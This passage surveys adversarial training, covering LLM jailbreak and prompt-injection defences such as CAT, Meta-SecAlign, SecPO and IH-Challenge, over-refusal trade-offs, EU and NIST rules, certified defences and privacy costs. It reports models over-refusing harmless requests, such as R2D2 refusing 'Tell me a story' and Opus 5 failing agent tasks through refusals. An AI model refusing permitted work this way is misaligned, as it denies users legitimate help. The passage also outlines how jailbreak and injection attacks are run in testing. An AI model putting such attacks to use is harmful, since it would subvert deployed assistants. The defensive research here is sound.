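The table shows results for two versions of the method. CAT uses the loss above, and CAPO uses a preference loss that keeps the model close to its original version without using any ordinary data. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GCG and PAIR are automated jailbreak attacks that operate on actual text.

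| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 97.5% | 69.4% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 65% | 67.3% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 90% | 67.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 100% | 54.3% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 100% | 50.7% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 100% | 60.3% | 75% | 87.5% |
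| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 42.5% | 61.7% | 0% | 60% |

With GCG as the test attack, training Phi-3-Mini with CAT is worthwhile only if more than 62% of requests are jailbreaks. The threshold for CAPO is 23%. These figures are rough because each rate behind them comes from only 40 requests.

R2D2 has the best MMLU score in its group but refuses more than half of harmless requests. MMLU tests can miss these refusals because they appear mainly in chats, and the tests usually leave out the formatting that marks a chat. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the original Zephyr refused none. R2D2 also refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite version. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so it had learned to refuse requests phrased that way.

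Training Gemma, a small language model, against one-step embedding attacks lowered the GCG attack's success rate by 62.5 points, about as much as training against ten-step attacks. The same training without attacks lowered it by only 2.5 points. In image classifiers, by contrast, training against one-step attacks often gives no resistance to the PGD attack.

### Attacking internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturb activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. They expected attacks on deeper layers to reach the source of harmful behaviour more directly, because those layers would represent more abstract features. They use PGD to search for changes at four layers that make a harmful answer more likely, and train the model to refuse despite them. The results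 for Llama-3-8B are below, with the last column averaged over six attacks.

| Training | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 63.8% | 19.6% |
| Refusal training without perturbations | 100% | 63.9% | 6.0% |
| Refusal training with embedding and activation attacks | 99.8% | 61.3% | 1.8% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement, with no measurable downside. The perturbations prevent most of the remaining successful attacks but lower the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

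Later work tried to close the gap between perturbed embeddings and real prompts. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the MixAT method adds some word-level attacks with little extra running time. Hu and colleagues argue that the larger problem is the choice of prompts to attack. Models trained this way can resist an optimised attack and still fail when someone rewords the request, because training covers only the neighbourhood of a fixed set of prompts.

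Their remedy uses a second language model to generate prompts that might produce a given harmful answer. For each of about 100 behaviours, it generates 1,000 prompts, and they keep the 16 most effective. They then run embedding attacks around those prompts, limiting the number of steps but not ε. They report considerably higher robustness than earlier methods achieved. Generated images helped CIFAR-10 classifiers in a similar way.

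### Which harmless requests do models refuse?

Models trained against attacks tend to refuse harmless prompts that resemble those attacks. *CHASE* (2026) trains a defender against an attacker that learns to rewrite harmful requests. The defender still answered more than 60% of harmless factual questions, but it refused over 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language, asked about fictional characters' privacy or were framed as games or stories. Jailbreaks often use such framings, so the refusals result directly from the training.

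Models that refuse more are not necessarily safer. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the model with the highest rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. This is consistent with a trade-off within each model, because developers start from different models and data, and some reach a better trade-off than others. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tries to improve the trade-off by training a model to consider the unsafe reading of an ambiguous request without letting that reading determine the answer.

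### Training against prompt injection

Defending against prompt injection has one advantage over defending against jailbreaks, because the software around the model can usually track where each text came from. It can label the user's request as trusted and a retrieved web page as untrusted. The model then has to learn to follow instructions only from the trusted text.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, build training examples from ordinary instructions with attached data. They insert an unrelated instruction into the data to make an attacked input x. The preferred answer, y⁺, is what the original model writes when the inserted instruction is absent. The rejected answer, y⁻, is what it writes in response to that instruction alone. Training minimises the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO),

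−log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and σ is the sigmoid function. There is no separate term for ordinary prompts. The comparison with π₀ limits how far the model drifts, and β sets how strongly.

SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request, in which case it often wrote nothing. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the insertions at the beginning of the data. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. AgentDojo and WASP test agents that use tools and browse the web, and SEP tests whether a model follows instructions hidden in data.

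| Measure | Original | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| SEP attack success | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success, GCG run against each model | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score against AgentDojo attacks means little because the model completed hardly any tasks. This damage barely showed in its MMLU score. The rise in completed tasks with Meta-SecAlign is specific to this model, which had often failed to call tools properly before. On Qwen3.6-27B, task completion fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

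Developers can also adjust the balance after training. Meta-SecAlign trains only LoRA's added matrices, and scaling them down moves the model back towards the original without retraining.

### Google's experience with Gemini

Shi and colleagues describe how Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. Google generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools, ran automated attacks on them, and paired each successful attack with a safe answer that carried out the user's request. It kept these answers close to the model's usual output to protect the model's general quality. The table shows how often attacks got the model to leak an invented passport number. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

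| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training lowered the attacks' average success rate from 89% to 42%. It worked best against Beam Search, which produces strings of random tokens, and worst against TAP, which writes natural language. The improvement looked much larger against a fixed set of attacks made for Gemini 2.0, whose success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

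Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss on other tasks and cite Gemini 2.5's high rank on a public leaderboard. This is weak evidence that adversarial training didn't harm performance on other tasks, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0. That difference also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain in robustness came from the training. A warning placed after the untrusted text lowered TAP's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%, so the training was most useful as one defense among several.

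### Stronger attacks during training

Attacks adapted to specific defences have since defeated many published ones, including Meta-SecAlign. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces Meta-SecAlign's weakness partly to the DPO loss, which ties the model to the original model's behaviour on attacked inputs, where the original is insecure. SecPO's only change is to compute the original model's terms in the loss (π₀) on the clean input, where that model behaves as it should.

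The change acts as an example weight. Let s measure how far the injection shifts the original model's preference towards the rejected answer, and let m be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. SecPO's gradient for an example has the same direction as DPO's but is larger by a factor of

(1 + exp(m)) / (1 + exp(m − βs)).

Suppose that β = 0.1 and s = 40. The factor is about 2 at the start of training, when m = 0, and about 15 once m reaches 3. By then DPO has almost stopped learning from the example, but SecPO is still learning from it. If the injection doesn't affect an example, s = 0 and the factor is 1, so the example keeps the weight it would have under DPO. By contrast, when steep example weights weakened image classifiers, safe examples had almost no influence.

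SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, a second language model proposes 240 injections, and training uses the most effective one. Embedding attacks would have been cheaper, but Chen, Peng and colleagues did not find them effective for this purpose. They ran the search while training an 8-billion-parameter model and reused the resulting data for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Mean of six task scores | Search attack, 800 tries | Trained attacker, 10 tries |
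|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 88.4% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Stronger attacks with DPO | 88.5% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| Stronger attacks with SecPO | 89.1% | 13.3% | 1.8% |

On AgentDojo, SecPO lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign to 8.8%, with 90.7% of ordinary tasks completed. Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate was only 2.9% against a fixed set of attacks from the same benchmark, so a static test would have missed nearly all of its weakness. The adaptive test has only 80 cases, and Chen, Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may yet defeat the SecPO model.

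A model that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against its model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. When Chen, Peng and colleagues ran the search attack on a model trained with the same recipe and data, the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time. Replacing the training data with their stronger injections lowered this rate to 34.4%.

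### Setting the balance through the data

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) adjusted the trade-off by choosing training tasks. In *IH-Challenge*, they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to prioritize its developers' instructions over users', and users' over text from tools. An attacker model writes conflicting instructions to attack the current version of the model, and a short program checks each answer. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that is not secret, and the model fails if it refuses them.

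Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Scores on science and mathematics held steady, but the model's win rate against an older model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving out the tasks against over-refusal had this effect:

| Training tasks | Robustness | Score on harmless look-alikes | Helpfulness in safety-sensitive chats |
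|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the over-refusal tasks | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

Without those tasks, the model gains 1.6 points of robustness and loses 11.9 points on harmless requests. If errors on attacks and harmless requests are equally bad, this is a net improvement only if more than 88% of requests are attacks.

People paid to break the model succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before training, but only 0.4% of their individual attempts worked. An attack success rate is therefore meaningful only if the number of attempts is stated, much as robust accuracy is meaningful only with a stated perturbation limit ε.

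### How recent models score

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve good or bad ends when they come from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. In the formula above, OpenAI is assuming a higher p for those users and accepting more over-refusal.

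Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe different balances between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in a coding test, but also refused more harmless ones. It found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless answers and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

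Over-refusal also depends on which harmless requests a test contains. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested Opus 5 on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which an agent must act on what it reads. Opus 5 completed 70.0% of them, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model. The researchers attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to excessive refusals.

Safeguards outside the model can cause additional refusals. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one set of benchmarks to an older model, and that another tester saw it refuse nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had found very low over-refusal on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Users experience the effects of both training and safeguards, so tests of the model alone can understate over-refusal.

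### Does robustness have to cost usefulness?

For image classifiers, non-robust features may make part of the accuracy loss permanent. There is less reason to expect a permanent loss from training against prompt injection, because the correct answer to an attacked input is the one the model would give without the injection, which the original model can already produce. If the labels for trusted and untrusted text are reliable, a model can in principle ignore every injection without performing worse on its tasks. SecPO's task scores are consistent with this.

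A conflict returns when the user wants the model to act on instructions in a document. The model must then decide which instructions the user would approve, and Chen, Peng and colleagues consider doing this reliably an open problem.

Jailbreaks are more like a photograph that could show either a bird or a deer. A novelist and a criminal can send the same words, and a model that receives only those words must treat both alike. Information about who is asking can sometimes distinguish the two requests, which more training can't do.

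## Does weighting adversarial risk make a system more trustworthy?

People trust a system when they are willing to rely on it, and a system is trustworthy when it deserves that reliance. The two can come apart. A misleading robustness score may win trust for a weak system, while a sound one goes unused because nobody has tested it in public. Adversarial training makes a system more trustworthy only if four things are true:

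1. Attacks are a real danger where the system will operate.
2. Giving adversarial risk more weight in training lowers the success of attacks in tests.
3. The improvement holds against the attackers that the system meets in use.
4. The improvement outweighs what the system loses, such as clean accuracy and privacy.

AutoAttack results clearly support the claim about tests, at least for small changes to images and for methods that held up when re-tested. Whether the other three claims hold depends on the system and how it is used.

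### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system does its intended job reliably, does not endanger people, withstands attacks, protects privacy and treats people fairly. Its outputs can be explained, and enough is known about it to hold someone accountable. NIST includes resistance to adversarial examples under security. It includes accuracy under validity and reliability, a necessary condition for trustworthiness.

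NIST acknowledges that accuracy and robustness can conflict, and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This rule is stricter than the break-even formulas, in which a large gain in robustness can offset a small loss elsewhere. Under it, if privacy is a system's weakest characteristic and adversarial training weakens it further, the system becomes less trustworthy however much its robust accuracy rises. But NIST also asks organisations to balance the characteristics according to context, so the rule is better treated as a warning than as a formula. NIST is revising the framework.

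The EU AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum score.

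In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental errors and faults. The Act puts what researchers call adversarial robustness under cybersecurity, where the standard seems slightly lower. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers. The Act also allows some acceptable remaining risk, so providers don't have to choose the most robust model available. Its duties cover the whole system, including sensors and databases, whereas most research tests only the model.

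Nolte and colleagues also find it unclear how measures of robustness should account for accuracy. Researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy drops from clean to attacked images, and count a smaller drop as better. By this measure, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is perfectly robust, because it is 10% accurate with or without an attack.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI set these dates and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission had argued for more time because the European standards bodies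 missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would explain how to comply.

### Real attackers rarely stay within ε

Attackers try to fool models in use. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed the camera pictures of someone else. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

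That is 2.2% of the uncertain samples, but it can't be used as the share of attacked inputs in the break-even formula, because a phishing page that completely fooled the detector would not have been marked as uncertain.

None of these attackers kept to a small ε, which is the main objection that Gilmer and colleagues raise against research on small perturbations. They sort attackers by what limits them:

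| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can see | No convincing real case found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
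| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Even when an attacker's changes must be invisible, a small ε rules out some that people hardly notice, such as moving a photograph sideways by one pixel.

The standard example of a subtly altered stop sign is also unconvincing. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A driverless car must cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a sign classifier should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to resist tiny changes.

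Attacks computed by optimisation work outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues cite printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. Both changes are plainly visible, though, so they are better evidence for concern about attacks in general than for choosing a small ε.

A better defence of small budgets is that an attacker who can do anything can also make small changes, so a model that fails against these has an obvious weakness. Removing that weakness helps if the attacker's other options take more effort. If cropping an image works just as well and takes no effort, resistance to small changes adds little security. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar case for testing before release, which can make an attack take more effort than many attackers will put in.

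### When a robustness score gives false assurance

A score measures how a particular version of a model performs against particular attacks. GAIRAT looked strong until researchers tried other attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues list many defences with the same history.

Changes made for deployment can also invalidate a score. Developers often quantise a model to run it on a phone, storing its weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can reduce robustness, so the developer has to test the quantised version. In a model that combines images with text or sound, an attack on only one kind of input can be enough to cause an error.

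A robust accuracy score is also easy to misread. With 70% robust accuracy, an attack on a randomly chosen input succeeds 30% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who has five inputs and needs only one success would get it 83% of the time.

### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no change to a given input within the budget can alter the model's answer. This removes one source of false assurance, because no later attack within that budget can overturn the result.

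One method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values each number in the network can take. In the linear example from the first section, with ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The score 2x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.1. It is always positive, so the answer cannot change. At ε = 0.3 the range is −0.1 to 1.7, which includes negative scores, so the method cannot guarantee the answer.

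In a deep network the ranges are often wider than they should be, because the method doesn't account for how numbers depend on each other. Suppose two units both equal x and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. Training then has to guard against outputs that no attack could produce.

This makes the training data hard to fit. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, trained three kinds of certified model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The models' clean accuracy stayed below 90% even on the training images, whereas plain adversarial training reached 99.93%. None of the three methods scaled to the large network used for CIFAR-10.

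Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the model chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model chooses the top class with probability p, where p is above one half, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. Doubling the noise would double R if p stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to classify. If p falls to 0.75, R is only 0.34, and the model will also make more mistakes on clean images. Since p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with a high probability that the developer chooses, not with certainty.

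The guaranteed region can be much smaller than the one used in ordinary tests. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than five times the guaranteed radius of 0.32. Like a test score, a certificate also does not cover attackers who ignore the budget.

Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three main classes of defence that have remained effective. All three sacrifice some accuracy and need more computation. A robustness certificate is therefore most useful where the perturbation budget corresponds to a real physical limit, such as the known error of a sensor, and mistakes are serious enough to justify the lost accuracy.

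### Do robust models have other advantages?

Supporters of adversarial training also claim, with some evidence, that it brings a model's internal representations closer to human perception. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarially trained models have "more semantic meaning than standard models". In the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, when an attack had spoiled an image, people often mistook it for the same wrong object that the leading robust network predicted. A reviewer may find such mistakes easier to understand. But Vassilev and colleagues also list a trade-off between robustness and explainability, so more natural features don't guarantee better explanations of a model's decisions.

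Weighting adversarial risk is also said to improve transfer to new tasks, on the theory that features an attacker can't easily reverse should also be dependable in new settings. Kumano's results only partly support this. When transformers classified kinds of image they had not seen in training, their robustness carried over, but their clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was about ten points lower than after ordinary training. Other forms of transfer, such as retraining part of a network for the new task, may give different results.

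A third claim concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues observed that many robust models are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. That difference helps in choosing which cases to send to a person, but it doesn't make a model calibrated. A model that gives 60% confidence to every right answer and 30% to every wrong one separates the two perfectly, yet it is badly calibrated because its 60% answers are always right and its 30% answers are always wrong.

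### The cost to privacy

Membership inference is an attack meant to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the data came from a hospital, membership reveals that someone was a patient there. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence in the correct class exceeds a threshold. For robust models, Song and colleagues usually did better by running PGD on the input before applying the threshold.

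They measured the attacker's success as an advantage over guessing, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they varied the share of training images under attack. Increasing this share directly gives adversarial risk more weight. Each row of the table uses the better of their two attacks.

| Share of training images attacked | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Membership advantage |
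|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.01% | 0% | 14.9% |
| Half | 87.78% | 43.23% | 34.4% |
| Three quarters | 86.68% | 45.66% | 44.4% |
| All | 87.25% | 46.61% | 51.3% |

Moving from half to all of the images raised PGD accuracy by 3.4 points and the attacker's advantage by 16.9. So the last increases in weight added little robustness and greatly reduced privacy. Training with a larger ε had a similar effect, raising the advantage from 33.1% at 2/255 to 51.3% at 8/255.

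The cause is the poor generalisation described earlier. The fully robust model resisted PGD on 96% of training images but only 47% of test images, so an image on which it resists PGD is more likely to have been in the training set. If this explanation is right, more training data should improve both robustness and privacy.

The choice of loss matters too. TRADES reached almost the same PGD accuracy, 46.50%, with an advantage of only 34.2%.

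*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the loss of privacy as a broad trade-off that also applies to certified defences. Song and colleagues' results are less uniform. On photographs of faces, one certified model gave attackers 4.5 times the advantage they had against the undefended model. On Fashion-MNIST, certified models leaked no more than the undefended one, probably because they fitted the training data poorly.

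Attackers can also try to reconstruct what the training data looked like. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) reconstructed faces from face recognition models and used a separate classifier to check whether each face showed the right person. An ordinary classifier recognised 43.0% of the faces reconstructed from one adversarially trained model, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of them. The features that bring a model closer to human perception also seem to make its training data easier to reconstruct.

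Undefended models also leak training data. When Smith and colleagues adapted their attack, reconstructions from an undefended model showed the right person 96.9% of the time on one dataset, up from 82.3% with the standard attack. Across 13 kinds of training, leakage followed clean and robust accuracy fairly closely when they used the adapted attack and the robust classifier. They leave open whether a defence can prevent reconstruction without losing robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* proposes a method, AT-AT, that deliberately gives up robustness to make reconstruction harder.

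#### Can training protect both?

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can influence a model, usually by clipping gradients and adding noise to them during training. Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, found that combining it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 cut clean accuracy from about 81% to below 39%, even with little noise. They propose a cheaper remedy, a penalty on the variance of the losses in each batch:

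total loss = average loss + λ × variance of the losses.

They measured how many training images an attacker could identify while wrongly accusing only one in a thousand outsiders:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.34% | 35.96% | 20.29% |
| With DeMem | 80.10% | 35.03% | 12.39% |
| TRADES | 80.76% | 44.36% | 12.07% |
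| TRADES with DeMem | 80.78% | 42.86% | 8.47% |

The DeMem penalty substantially reduces leakage but also lowers robust accuracy by one or two points. TRADES alone limits leakage as well as plain adversarial training with the penalty does, and it is more robust. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where an attacker could still identify 64.65% of the training images after plain adversarial training with DeMem, compared with 67.23% without it.

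Luo and Li attribute the effect to less memorisation of hard examples, but their formula doesn't fit that explanation well. The gradient of the total loss weights each example by 1 + 2λ × (its loss − the average loss), so hard examples get more weight. More likely, the penalty stops the model from becoming extremely confident on easy training examples.

Certified robustness can also protect the privacy of a model's users. *Robust Privacy* (2026) considers someone who sees a model's answer and tries to work out the input. If the answer is provably the same for every input within a certain distance of the real one, it reveals almost nothing about which of those inputs the user submitted. In one test, the typical range of sensitive-attribute values consistent with the answer widened from 23.50 to 29.96. This does not protect the people in the model's training data or stop anyone from copying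 the model.

### A malware filter

Take an invented company that screens a million files a year, of which 10,000 are malicious. A false alarm costs one unit of staff time, and a missed malicious file costs 100. The company can choose between two models:

| Error rate | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on harmless files | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed malware, not reworked | 5% | 6% |
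| Missed malware, reworked within the test budget | 90% | 40% |

Suppose first that attackers rework 20% of the malicious files. The ordinary model raises 4,950 false alarms and misses 2,200 malicious files, for a total cost of 224,950. The robust model raises 9,900 false alarms but misses only 1,280 malicious files. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Cost, ordinary model | Cost, robust model |
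|---|---|---|
| 20% reworked, test result holds | 224,950 | 137,900 |
| 20% reworked, robust model misses 85% of them in use | 224,950 | 227,900 |
| 1% reworked, test result holds | 63,450 | 73,300 |

If attackers rework 20% of malware, the robust model is worth using if it misses fewer than 83.5% of the reworked files in practice. To do that, it needs to keep only 6.5 of the 50 percentage points it gained in the test. If it keeps the whole gain, it is better once attackers rework more than about 3% of malware.

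Even the 6.5 points might not survive against real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues point out that malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working, and that some already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. A budget that allows only small changes to the file's measured features does not describe these attackers. The company should therefore rework real malware with the tools that attackers use, and compare both models on the results before choosing one.

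Developers of a malware detector could also apply the adversarial term only to malicious files, since attackers rarely gain from making a harmless file look dangerous. That might avoid some of the extra false alarms. Gilmer and colleagues add that companies often use such detectors knowing that a determined attacker can fool them, for example to send files to the right experts. A detector used this way needs less robustness than one that works alone.

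### What the developer should disclose

NIST asks developers to report accuracy together with realistic test sets and details of the method, and suggests separate results for different parts of the data. For a model trained against attacks, a buyer needs at least the following:

- **Threat model:** who might attack, what they know, and what they can change. For the malware filter, this means any rewriting that keeps the program working, with a statement of how much of that the tests covered.
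- **Attacks used:** the name and settings of each attack, the number of attempts, and whether anyone adapted an attack to this model. The tests should use the deployed version, after any quantisation.
- **Chosen weight:** the trade-off weight and any example weights, with the assumed share of attacked inputs and the assumed cost of each error. The filter's developer would state that the choice assumes that attackers rework 20% of malware and that a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.
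- **Clean gap:** the accuracy lost compared with an undefended model of the same architecture, trained on the same data. The filter needs separate figures for false alarms and missed malware, because their costs differ so much.
- **Worst class:** clean and robust accuracy for the class that does worst, such as the family of malware that the filter misses most often.
- **Privacy:** the success of a membership inference attack on the robust and undefended models, if the training data include personal or confidential records.
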